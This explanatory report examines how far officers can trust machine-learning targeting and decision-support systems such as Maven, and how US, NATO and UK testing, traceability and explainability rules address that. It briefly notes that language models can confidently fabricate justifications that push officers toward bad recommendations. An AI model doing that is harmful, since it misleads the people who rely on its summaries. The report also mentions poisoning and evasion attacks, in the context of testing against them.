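# Military trust in machine-learning decision support: robustness, accountability and documentation

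## What military decision-support systems do and what trusting them means

A military decision-support system is software that gives a commander or staff officer information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Armed forces use decision-support systems for maintenance, supply and personnel, but most of the dispute is about targeting, which means finding people or objects to attack, checking them, choosing a weapon and approving the strike. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that the long debate about autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from decision-support systems, which may matter more.

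Computers have done parts of the work for decades. Older systems follow rules that programmers wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. Nadibaidze and colleagues mention a formula for an aircraft's range. For example, an aircraft with 6,000 kilograms of fuel that burns 2,000 kilograms an hour at 800 kilometres an hour can fly 2,400 kilometres, which anyone can check by hand. Newer systems contain machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples. These models can pick out a vehicle in drone video or summarise reports, but nobody can check their output with a hand calculation like the one for range.

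### The Maven Smart System

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, a platform that the US government owns and Palantir develops. It began in April 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to apply machine learning to drone footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir then built a full command-and-control platform, software that a headquarters uses to follow events and direct its forces.

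In Palantir's public demonstrations, Maven draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. It also handles about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials cited in Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Image models put yellow boxes around possible targets, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The AI Asset Tasking Recommender then matches weapons and munitions to each target. NATO's version compares options by the nearest available forces, the time to strike and the fuel required, according to 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian account of reporting by The Times. Soldiers give the final approval for any use of weapons, according to Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής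 Νοημοσύνης*, which relays Reuters. The Pentagon has also begun to use Maven for supply chains, force readiness and budget data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, named after the head of the department's AI office.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Much of the growth followed Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it its own protected place in multi-year budgets. Since 1 October a new licence has opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves.

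NATO acquired its version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that it reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026 and has security accreditation for classified networks. Three months earlier, Vice Admiral James Morley, whose headquarters was about to receive the software, told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

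Officials describe Maven's performance mostly in terms of volume and speed. They credit it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The director of the agency that then oversaw Maven said it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. With about 20 people, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. None of these figures gives the share of recommendations that were right or the share that operators rejected, and an officer deciding how far to rely on the next recommendation would need both.

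### One recommendation, from sensor to approval

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a lorry beside a warehouse, and a few minutes later an officer reads a recommendation to strike a mobile missile launcher. The recommendation comes from a decision pipeline, which is the whole chain from sensors and databases through models and ranking to the officer's screen.

The drone's camera records the lorry from one side, in evening light, for forty seconds. Cloud, a bad angle or a decoy can spoil the picture, and drone coverage is uneven. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists sensor availability and deception among the things that skew the data behind decision-support systems. The officer can watch the clip but can't tell from the screen when no drone was overhead.

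The software then matches the lorry's position to a database record for the warehouse, which an analyst once entered as a military depot. That entry may be wrong because the army moved out years ago, or because the coordinates belong to the building across the street. Every later step would then repeat the error, even though no model had made a mistake. The officer sees the word "depot" on a map. Without the entry's provenance (where the information came from, when, and who has changed or checked it since), the officer can't tell whether the record dates from last week or eight years ago.

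Next a detection model labels the lorry. Its output is a box, a category and often a score, such as "launcher, 0.91". CSET warns that models are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A model that learned to recognise launchers from desert photographs may mistake a crane lorry in snow for a launcher and still give it a high score, because the same calculation produces both the label and the score. The officer can compare the label with the picture but cannot see the training photographs, and so cannot tell whether they included anything like this scene.

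Meanwhile, a language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words, summarizes intercepted messages and reports in two lines about a missile unit moving into the district. CSET is concerned that these models can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. To catch a fabrication in the fluent summary, the officer has to open the original reports, if the summary links to them, and find time to read them.

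Ranking software may put a lorry at the top of a list of targets and pair it with an aircraft. The order depends on how designers weighed speed, fuel, the importance of the target and the strength of the evidence. A target can come first because an aircraft happens to be nearby. The officer sees the top of the list and may never learn which targets the software left out. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) says that sorting and filtering information for decision-makers may complicate existing ideas of responsibility, even though the software does not make the decision.

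The display turns all this into shapes and colours. Scores of 0.91 and 0.62 may both appear as a yellow box. The absence of a blue outline can mean either that there is no protected site there or that nobody recorded one.

The officer then approves the strike, rejects it or passes it up the chain of command. The evidence may look stronger than it is. The depot label and the written summary seem to confirm each other, but if both rely on one old database entry, the officer is counting the same evidence twice. The officer also has little time. If 20 people shared 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. This calculation combines two advertised figures and does not describe how any real cell worked, but it shows roughly how little checking the highest rates would allow.

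An enemy can also cause errors by interfering with data, models and computing infrastructure. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* treats this as a familiar kind of cyber risk with larger consequences, because commanders will depend on the software to see and decide under pressure. It adds that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for human error.

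### Why a learned model is opaque

Most of the pipeline is ordinary software, where an engineer can look up a database entry or read the ranking formula. The learned models are different because of how engineers make them.

To a detection model, an image is a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A single unit in the model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes on the total if it is above zero:

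y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Thousands of such units feed thousands more, and the last layer gives a score for each category. The weights start out more or less random. Engineers run a labelled image through the model, measure how far the scores are from the correct label, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. They repeat this with many images, in Maven's case millions.

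A model's trained weights determine what it does. Anyone with access can read them, but they contain no explicit rule such as "call it a launcher if it has a tube longer than four metres". Recognising a launcher depends on a great many weights, each of which also helps recognise other things. If most launchers in the training images stood on concrete, the model may respond partly to concrete, and nobody could tell this from reading the code. Such models are commonly called "black boxes", a term Nadibaidze and colleagues use for systems whose path from input to output is hard to understand.

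Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity. Even if Palantir published every weight in Maven, there would still be no readable rule for how the model reaches its outputs. But engineers can test an opaque model by comparing its outputs with known answers.

### Terms

Five words recur in official documents, and people often use them loosely. The lorry helps to keep them apart.

- **Reliability** means performing acceptably in the conditions for which designers built the system. A detector made for deserts is reliable if it gets launchers right in deserts.
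- **Robustness** means responding acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those, as with snow, a damaged camera or a decoy. Official definitions vary.
- **Traceability** is the ability to follow a recommendation back to its data, model version, design choices and requirements. An investigator could find the drone clip, the depot record and the exact version of the model.
- **Explainability** is the ability to say, in terms a person can use, why the system gave an output: for instance, that the label depended mainly on the shape of the lorry's roof.
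- **Accountability** is an identified person's duty to answer for the outcome, with the information and power needed to do so. An officer who could neither check the recommendation nor refuse it would be a poor candidate.

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. An investigator may use complete logs to identify the model involved but find that nobody can explain its output. A system may also give a clear explanation for a wrong label.

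Trust in this setting means reliance, that is, what the officer does with a recommendation. Trust is calibrated when reliance is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 recommendations are sound. An officer who accepts all of them acts on ten bad ones. A second officer, who has heard that the system is 90 per cent accurate, rejects ten at random and, on average, rejects nine sound recommendations and one bad one. The second officer's overall level of trust matches the system's accuracy but does almost no good. To calibrate trust, an officer needs some sign that a particular recommendation is weaker than others.

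Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. CSET expects such biases to matter most under stress. It also describes an organisational version, in which a headquarters cuts time or staff because it overestimates what the software can do.

### Three sets of official principles

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The department's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Britain's five principles, from 2022, are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding,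 bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

The lists overlap heavily. The American text provides for testing of "safety, security and effectiveness", NATO replaces "effectiveness" with "robustness", and the UK wants systems "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Both the American and the NATO texts confine the testing to defined uses, which leaves open what happens when a war moves outside them. On understanding, the American principle concentrates on auditable methods, data sources and documentation. The British one gives more attention to the operator, who may need to know how a system can fail and where not to use it. It acknowledges that some machine learning is hard to explain fully, and requires instead that the ministry be able to audit either the system or its outputs to a level that satisfies the people formally accountable. The UK also goes furthest on responsibility, saying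 that the designated duty holder should accept the role only if satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risk.

All three sets of principles still appear to be in force. NATO revised its strategy in July 2024 and made implementing the principles a priority, according to NATO (2024). The UK government's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) cites the 2022 policy alongside JSP 936, a later directive on dependable AI in defence. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, described the 2020 principles as adopted policy, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 replaced earlier national security guidance on AI. It sets its own requirement that systems be reliable, robust, steerable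 and controllable, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*.

The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles are in force, but their effect in practice seems limited. In 2021 the Pentagon added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, but it issued them in a memo rather than a department instruction, as the GAO's Alissa Czyz points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The division in charge was also short-staffed, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned efforts remained incomplete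 in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A June 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would make the 2020 principles binding for weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets, but it went to committee and is not law.

### What trust should rest on

The principles cover nearly everything a careful buyer might want but do not rank them. When time, money or secrecy forces a choice, people give four different answers about which principle should come first.

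Some would base trust on test results, so that an officer may rely on a system to the extent that it has done well in trials resembling the conditions of use. Others put traceable records first, because an officer has to judge one recommendation at a time and cannot tell from a system's good average whether that recommendation relies on a depot entry that is eight years old.

The current Pentagon leadership favours fielding systems quickly and holding commanders responsible for decisions made with them. On this view, commanders already answer for decisions they make on imperfect information, and troops learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

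The remaining answer is to limit use. CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when, where and in what context staff may use a system. Stricter limits would exclude opaque advice from certain decisions, even if the system had performed well in tests.

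## The view that trust should rest on test results

People who would base trust on test results point out that soldiers already rely on many things they cannot explain. A patrol will follow an explosives-detection dog without knowing what it smells or why it sits down. They trust the dog because handlers have repeatedly hidden samples and counted how often it found them. Surgeons relied on general anaesthetics for generations with only a rough idea of how they cause unconsciousness, because they could see how often patients woke up safely.

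On this view, an explanation is worth having only if it leads to fewer mistakes. Suppose one model gives a readable reason for each label but mistakes 40 of every 1,000 civilian lorries for launchers. A second model gives no reasons but makes that mistake with only 10. Both find the same share of real launchers. A commander who picks the first model for its explanations puts the people in 30 more of every 1,000 civilian lorries at risk.

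The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) comes close to this view. It accepts that nobody may be able to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, and continues: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." The ministry reasons that testers can still measure the overall risk of using a system, and its owners can weigh that risk against the benefit.

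Tests can also compare the software with whatever it replaces. Human analysts misread pictures too, and their explanations of why may be wrong. JSP 936 lets a project team argue that an AI system carries no more risk than the people or software it replaces, and gives route planning as an example. To make that argument, the team needs error rates for both the system and the human planners, preferably on the same routes.

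Besides testing, the directive says that models should provide explanations and measures of uncertainty suited to their users, and it forbids using AI where gaps in the evidence leave too much risk. Its cover note calls the document an "aiming point" because many of the tools for meeting it are still in development.

### What testers must do

Two US Department of Defense documents describe the testing in more detail. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which is binding, governs operational testing, in which independent testers find out whether troops can do their job with a system in realistic conditions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory, covers testing while engineers are still building the system.

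The guidebook and the manual both still appear to be current. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy engineering officer's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the manual as current. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no replacement for the guidebook or for the manual's parent instruction. There is still no formal policy on developmental testing of AI. In the meantime, the responsible office's web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, refers readers to the guidebook. JSP 936 remains the main British framework, though its terms require a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

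Under the guidebook, testers start planning before a model is finished, because developers retrain it many times and each version needs measuring. Starting early also lets them object to a requirement such as "detects launchers reliably" until someone rewrites it as something a trial can measure. Under the manual, the test strategy must cover each model in a system and the models' combined results. The strategy must also name the performance measures, explain how testers will assess operators and software together, and include a plan for spotting changes that call for more testing. Testers also advise on the contract so that they can get access to the supplier's training data, models and training methods.

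The data come next. The Department of Defense manual divides them into four sets.

| Data set | What people do with it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model's weights to it | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Developers check the model's learning and adjust its settings | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model on the same examples | Both |
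| Independent test | Testers measure the model on examples that its developers have never seen | Testers only |

The independent set must not share any items with the other three. It has to resemble real operations, include faulty inputs, and mix familiar conditions with new ones. For the launcher detector in the earlier example, the set could contain desert pictures, snow pictures and a few frames from a broken camera. Testers are supposed to enlarge the set over time.

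Britain similarly requires a separate verification team to check the model on the team's own data. JSP 936 adds that the team should, where possible, collect these data separately rather than take a share of the developers' data. Frames from one drone flight share the same light, weather and often lorry, so a model can do well on frames held back from that flight without having learned much about lorries in general. The verification data should also include cases inside, at the edge of and outside the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system should work.

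Testers then measure the model by itself. The manual names three basic measures:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all answers

precision = launchers correctly flagged ÷ everything flagged

recall = launchers correctly flagged ÷ all launchers present

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. The model flags 30 vehicles, and 15 of them are launchers. Its precision is 15 ÷ 30, or 50 per cent, and its recall is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent. It also correctly leaves 965 vehicles unflagged, so its accuracy is 980 ÷ 1,000, or 98 per cent. A model that never flagged anything would also have an accuracy of 98 per cent.

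Testers cannot try every input. A black-and-white picture of only 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, which is more than a million trillion trillion. Aircraft testers cannot try every combination of conditions either, but an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly. If it flies well at 3,000 and 5,000 metres, it will almost certainly fly well at 4,000, and testers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook explains that machine-learning models often lack this smoothness. A tiny change in the input can flip the output, and no theory predicts where that will happen, so a detector may recognise a lorry at 500 and 1,000 metres but miss it at 750.

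The guidebook therefore separates average from worst-case performance. Ordinary statistical trials can estimate the average. To find the worst cases, testers search for failures one input at a time, using each result to choose the next. The guidebook also requires tests against hostile interference, such as poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and evasion (deceiving the finished model, for instance with paint or decoys). There are separate disputes about how much such searches can prove and how many examples a trial needs.

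A model that passes its tests in isolation may still fail as part of the decision pipeline. Engineers sometimes compress a model to run on a smaller computer, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider how this affects its performance. They must also examine how the model works with other components and the consequences of an error. In the lorry example, even a perfect detector would contribute to a bad recommendation if the database record for the warehouse was out of date.

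Trials with operators follow. Testers assess how easy the system is to use and how good the instructions are. They also examine whether operators can predict the system's behaviour, including when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. For example, a trial could measure calibrated trust directly by giving an officer 20 recommendations, three of them wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones and how many of the sound ones the officer rejects. The manual also lists interpretability, the degree to which people can interpret a model's decisions, among the things to evaluate, so explanations have a place even in a scheme that relies on trials.

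Testing continues after fielding because conditions and equipment change, for example when winter comes, the enemy repaints its vehicles or a drone gets a new camera. Program managers have to set criteria that trigger new tests, and testers have to support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. JSP 936 requires testers to recheck a retrained model's old abilities along with its new ones, since a model can lose one skill while learning another. It also says a subject expert should check outputs that support risky decisions. The GAO's survey of Pentagon projects suggests that practice may fall well short of this.

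### The military delta

Armed forces buy much of their AI from companies that built it for civilian customers. JSP 936 uses the term "military delta" for the difference between the conditions a civil product was designed for and the conditions of military use. The buyer has to identify that difference, test the product under the military conditions and measure how far performance drops.

A model that counts lorries for a motorway authority might work with fixed cameras, good lighting and drivers who are not trying to hide. An army that wanted to use it on drone video would have to test it with moving cameras, smoke, damaged vehicles and camouflage nets, and against people who study the model and try to fool it. The Ministry of Defence singles out this last difference because an adversary's deliberate interference changes what safety and security require. An enemy may look for the model's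 weak points and then use the same trick on every drone that runs it.

The directive explicitly requires testing of the military delta, meaning the differences between civilian and military use, in its passage on robots and autonomous systems. Other clauses require much the same work for decision-support software. A team that has shown good performance in another environment must analyse and mitigate the differences between that environment and the one where the software will be used. Security analysis must cover attempts to induce wrong outputs. The ministry must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds, and if a supplier's evidence is insufficient, the ministry's own team may have to produce the rest. Military testing therefore starts from the supplier's civilian record, but even an excellent record cannot replace it.

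### Why language models strain the scheme

The launcher detector has one task, a fixed list of labels and a right answer for every picture. A general-purpose language model may summarise intercepted messages, draft a supply plan and compare courses of action, all in the same day. Testers first have to decide what counts as an error, because two good summaries of the same reports can have almost no sentences in common, and a summary can be accurate in every line yet omit the one report that mattered.

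These models also do things nobody explicitly trained them to do. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. Testers therefore have to find out both how well a model does its assigned task and which other tasks it can do reliably, since staff will try them. It is also harder for testers to guarantee that their independent examples are new to the model, because a supplier may refuse to show what text it used for training.

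Fast updates also make testing harder. A January 2026 Pentagon memorandum makes it a main buying criterion that the newest commercial models can reach users within 30 days of public release. Yet Courtney finds that security authorisation for military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. A full round of operational tests for each new version would also be hard to fit into 30 days.

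The American manual excludes generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images, until test procedures mature. The guidebook, published two months later, describes the testing of such models as "still in its infancy". The most detailed binding rules therefore cover the model that labels the lorry but not the model that writes the two-line summary beside it.

The Pentagon has partial substitutes. CDO Magazine reported in February 2024 that the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, had engaged Scale AI to build benchmark tests for military uses of language models. The CDAO later published assessments and tools for project leaders (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). In section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress then ordered a team to write a department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures by June 2027 (AI Law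 Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). Assessments of major AI systems are due by 2028 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*). Until then, much depends on guidance and on what each program decides to measure.

Britain took the opposite approach and put language models under the same directive, JSP 936, as everything else, apart from low-risk office tools. JSP 936 warns that language models' believable but wrong outputs may mislead operators into poor decisions. It says teams should identify other sources of information wherever AI advises an operator, so that they can see how much influence the AI has. These precautions are sensible, but they do not include a method for scoring a summary in testing.

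The newer British instrument is the AI Model Arena, a platform where suppliers run their models on the Ministry of Defence's own tasks. The ministry announced it in November 2025 in *Launching the AI Model Arena*. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*, it went live in March 2026. It can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry uses the results to pick candidates for further work, and fuller testing is supposed to follow before deployment.

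In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence opened an Arena competition for models that detect military objects from drones. The ministry's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* promised to judge suppliers on how their models perform "rather than on written proposals alone". The first stage ran for less than four weeks, and suppliers who reached the second were to work with military users and increasingly representative data. Judging performance is a clear improvement, but the older test methods already suit object detection, so the competition does little to settle how to test a language model that advises a headquarters.

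An Arena score also applies only to the task that the ministry set. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, illustrates the problem with Raven Assist, a fictional tool that a defence organisation buys to sort sensor data. Analysts come to rely on it closer to live missions, a contractor connects it to another system, and its output ends up supporting a decision about where to send a drone. The model is unchanged, but the early tests no longer match its use. Test results can also stop applying because the model changes. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that the British government has awarded a contract for software that will let the ministry switch between suppliers' models without replacing the systems underneath. Each switch would put a different model behind the same screen, and the old model's test results would not apply to it.

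### Flattering numbers

Critics object that suppliers can make test results misleading through their choice of data, conditions and measure. A supplier of the launcher detector described above, for example, would rather advertise 98 per cent accuracy than 50 per cent precision. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, call this practice "probability hacking" and work through two invented cases about radar that detects small drones.

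In the first case, a start-up wins a tender with the best scores in both urban and rural areas. It does not disclose that it trained and checked its model only on fixed-wing drones, which look like small aeroplanes. Attackers then send a drone with rotors to a public event, and the radar misses it. The start-up did not mean to deceive anyone, but Janssens and Middeldorp count the case as a form of probability hacking because the unrepresentative data skewed both the model's performance and its evaluation.

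In the second case, which involves fraud, a military buyer demands at least 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer uses data from clear, dry days only, and an employee manipulates the figure to reach the target. When the buyer later asks how the company built and tested the model, the company cites trade secrets. A hailstorm then makes the system trigger too early, the defenders have no time to reload, and the base is lost. Janssens and Middeldorp argue that a fixed threshold can encourage this behaviour because it rewards suppliers for reaching a number. They want suppliers to register their research design in advance, including their data and later updates, so that others can challenge the result.

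The cases are hypothetical and do not show how common such manipulation is. Defenders of testing can also answer much of the objection by proposing tests that the supplier does not control. An employee can adjust the company's own figures but not a score on data that government testers have withheld. Writing access terms into the contract would settle trade-secret objections before the purchase. Independent testers could still repeat the start-up's mistake if nobody thought to include drones with rotors.

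Held-back data also become less useful with repeated use. The Arena gives suppliers feedback so that they can improve their models, and a supplier that submits often enough may end up tuning its model to the test. Even without feedback, picking the top scorer from a large field tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. If 100 models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, luck alone will usually lift the best score on a test of 400 pictures to about 94 per cent. The ministry can correct for this by testing the finalists again on fresh pictures and ignoring their first scores.

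Relying on test results requires independent testers with enough staff and authority, but the Pentagon cut its operational test office in 2025. The services also disagree about what counts as enough evidence. Courtney points out that each sets its own sample sizes, statistical methods and attack scenarios, so a model that satisfies the Air Force's testers has no formal standing with the Navy's testers.

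Independent testers acting in good faith may still choose the wrong measure. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical scores may not reflect performance in operations, and recommends that program offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators. JSP 936 also says that developers should justify the measures they use to tune a model. Testers can report both of the launcher detector's error rates, but commanders and their legal advisers have to decide how many missed launchers are acceptable to spare one crane lorry.

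## The view that recommendations must be traceable and understandable

Even after commanders have decided how many missed launchers they can accept, an officer still has to decide whether to act on a recommendation about a particular lorry. A test score only describes how the system performed across many cases. People who put traceability first argue that the officer needs facts about this recommendation, such as where its data came from, which model processed them and what led to the result.

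Suppose 95 of every 100 recommendations are sound. Ten of the 100 rely on a database record more than five years old, and four of those ten are wrong, compared with one of the other 90. An officer who knows only the test score will have 95 per cent confidence in every recommendation. An officer who can also see the age of each record can treat the ten as 60 per cent reliable and the rest as about 99 per cent reliable, and could catch four of the five errors by sending just those ten for checking. Testers would still have to discover that old records are a problem, but the officer can use their finding only if the screen shows the date of each record.

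The officer also needs to know whether the test score applies to tonight's conditions. Testers examine a particular version of a system under particular conditions, using a sample of cases and measures they have chosen. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that the results support a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches real operations. An officer looking at a lorry in snow can make that comparison only with some record of what the testers covered. Without one, the officer can accept or reject the label "launcher, 0.91" but has nothing to check before acting on it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) raises this objection about AI classifications in general.

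If the strike killed warehouse workers, an investigator must find out whether the error came from the database entry, the detector, the written summary or the officer. More trials cannot settle that, because a system that is right 99 per cent of the time may still have been wrong that evening. The remedy also depends on the answer. If an analyst entered the wrong coordinates, the headquarters should check that analyst's other entries, and retraining the detector would not fix the problem.

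According to Defence Connect's *From hardware to algorithms*, Australian officials have described software that would rank a commander's options and show each with full traceability to its source data, while officers remained personally accountable. Such traceability is fairly easy to provide for a database record but much harder for a label produced by a learned model.

### True reasons and plausible ones

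Many explanations can fit the same decision. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify explanations by where they come from. An "introspective" explanation draws on the process that produced the decision. A "post-hoc rationalisation" comes from another source, often a second program that takes the model's inputs and outputs and produces an explanation consistent with them.

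In the lorry's case, a second program might report that the detector responded to the shape of the roof when it actually responded to the concrete under the lorry. That explanation fits this picture, but an officer who believed it would be surprised when the detector missed a launcher standing on grass.

Sheh and Monteath accept a merely plausible explanation when little is at stake, as when someone asks a service robot why it took a detour. For investigations and legal compliance they want the true reason, and they advise extreme caution with techniques that cannot give it. They say most explanation methods for machine learning produce rationalisations to some degree, and users may be unable to tell. Printing out a neural network's weights would not help, but models built as chains of explicit rules can give true reasons that people can read.

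They also want explanations that trace a model's output to its training data. Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that mattered most would help engineers see what went wrong in that picture. Knowing which training examples led the model to rely on those pixels could help them work out where else it will make the same mistake and how to fix it.

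One possible compromise is to combine a learned model with written rules. The white paper on civilian research cites KI Wissen, an automated-driving project that developed such hybrids, including explainable recognition of pedestrians and objects. The white paper argues that a military system could similarly combine threat labels with explicit rules of engagement. An officer could then see which rule applied, but might still not understand why the model assigned the label that triggered it.

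Experiments are needed to show whether any kind of explanation improves an operator's decisions. The argument for giving investigators the true reasons for a recommendation does not depend on the results, because an investigator has days to study what an officer must absorb in a minute.

### What Britain requires

The Ministry of Defence puts performance ahead of explaining individual decisions, but its directive JSP 936 still sets detailed requirements for understanding AI systems. Project teams must identify every group that deals with a system, analyse what each group does with it, and determine how much each needs to understand to act responsibly. The directive recommends, but does not require, that explanations suit the different groups.

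For the launcher detector, an engineer would need to know which pictures it was trained on. An officer reading its output would need to know that it does badly in snow, and a commander would need to know the overall risk of using it in a winter campaign. *How much understanding is sufficient?*, a card in a British training tool for defence project teams, describes the right level of understanding as the minimum each group needs for safe and ethical engagement. Another card, *The UK's AI Principles*, suggests giving operators a summary of the risks where full detail would overwhelm them. A summary saves time, but the officer then relies on whoever wrote it.

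Teams must consider security, privacy and intellectual property when they decide what to reveal about a system. If they have good reason to withhold something, they should find another way to help people understand the system well enough. For example, a supplier could keep its model's weights secret but let the ministry's engineers run their own experiments on the model.

The directive's clause on advice covers both an operator's other sources of information and the provenance of those sources. Provenance matters because two sources may share the same origin. Suppose a database record and a patrol report are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but if the patrol copied its report from the database, both will be wrong 10 per cent of the time and the officer learns nothing from their agreement. The clause is only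 a recommendation, and a team can formally follow it without giving the officer time to consult the other source.

Teams must label documents and images as AI-made if AI helped produce them, so a two-line AI summary of intercepted messages would need a label. For high-risk products, whoever owns the risk of a decision should also be able to find out how developers built the AI and how others checked it.

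### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Engineers have long had a way to show that software does what its buyer asked for. They begin with a requirement for the whole system, turn it into high-level requirements for what the software must do, and break those into low-level requirements for how it will do it. Each low-level requirement leads to a piece of code and a test. Engineers can trace these links in both directions, from a requirement to the code that meets it and from a piece of code to the reason it exists.

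The following invented example compares two parts of one system. The first locates a lorry on the map, and the second classifies it as a launcher or not.

| Level | Map software | Launcher detector |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Show staff where launchers are | Show staff where launchers are |
| High-level requirement | Turn a position in the picture into a position on the ground | Find at least 90 per cent of launchers, with and without snow |
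| Low-level requirement | Distance = height ÷ tan(camera angle below the horizon) | None that anyone can write down |
| Implementation | A few lines of code | Trained weights |
| Check | 1,000 metres and 45° must give 1,000 metres | Results on a set of test pictures |

If the map software puts a lorry in the wrong place over flat ground, an engineer can check the formula by hand. For a height of 1,000 metres and an angle of 30 degrees, the formula puts the lorry about 1,732 metres away. If the code gives another figure, the engineer knows which line to examine and which requirement it breaks.

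The detector's weights contain no written rule for detecting launchers in snow. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that machine learning often breaks traceability in both directions at the low-level requirements, making it difficult to ensure that the software meets the requirements passed to it.

Under the proposed substitute, teams trace the high-level requirement to the training process. Where a model learns a behaviour, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of that high-level requirement. The high-level requirement must describe the conditions of use, including how the training and test data should be distributed. The data should be relevant to the task, complete across the conditions, balanced so that the model learns rare objects, and accurate, which includes being collected with sensors like those on the real system. Teams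 must also record the data's provenance from collection until the model receives them.

Suppose the army expects 30 per cent of launchers to be in snow. The team has 1,000 test pictures of launchers, only 20 of them in snow. The detector finds 910 of the 980 launchers elsewhere and 5 of the 20 in snow. That makes 915 out of 1,000, or 91.5 per cent, which appears to meet the 90 per cent requirement. In the expected mix, however, the result would be:

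0.7 × (910 ÷ 980) + 0.3 × (5 ÷ 20) = 0.65 + 0.075 = 72.5 per cent

The detector fails because snow made up only 2 per cent of the pictures, not the 30 per cent that the data requirement specified. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise estimate, so the team needs more in any case. It could film in winter or generate artificial snow scenes. The ministry advises care with artificial data, because a model may pick up on features that a person would not notice. The team could also restrict the approved conditions to ground without snow and tell operators about the restriction.

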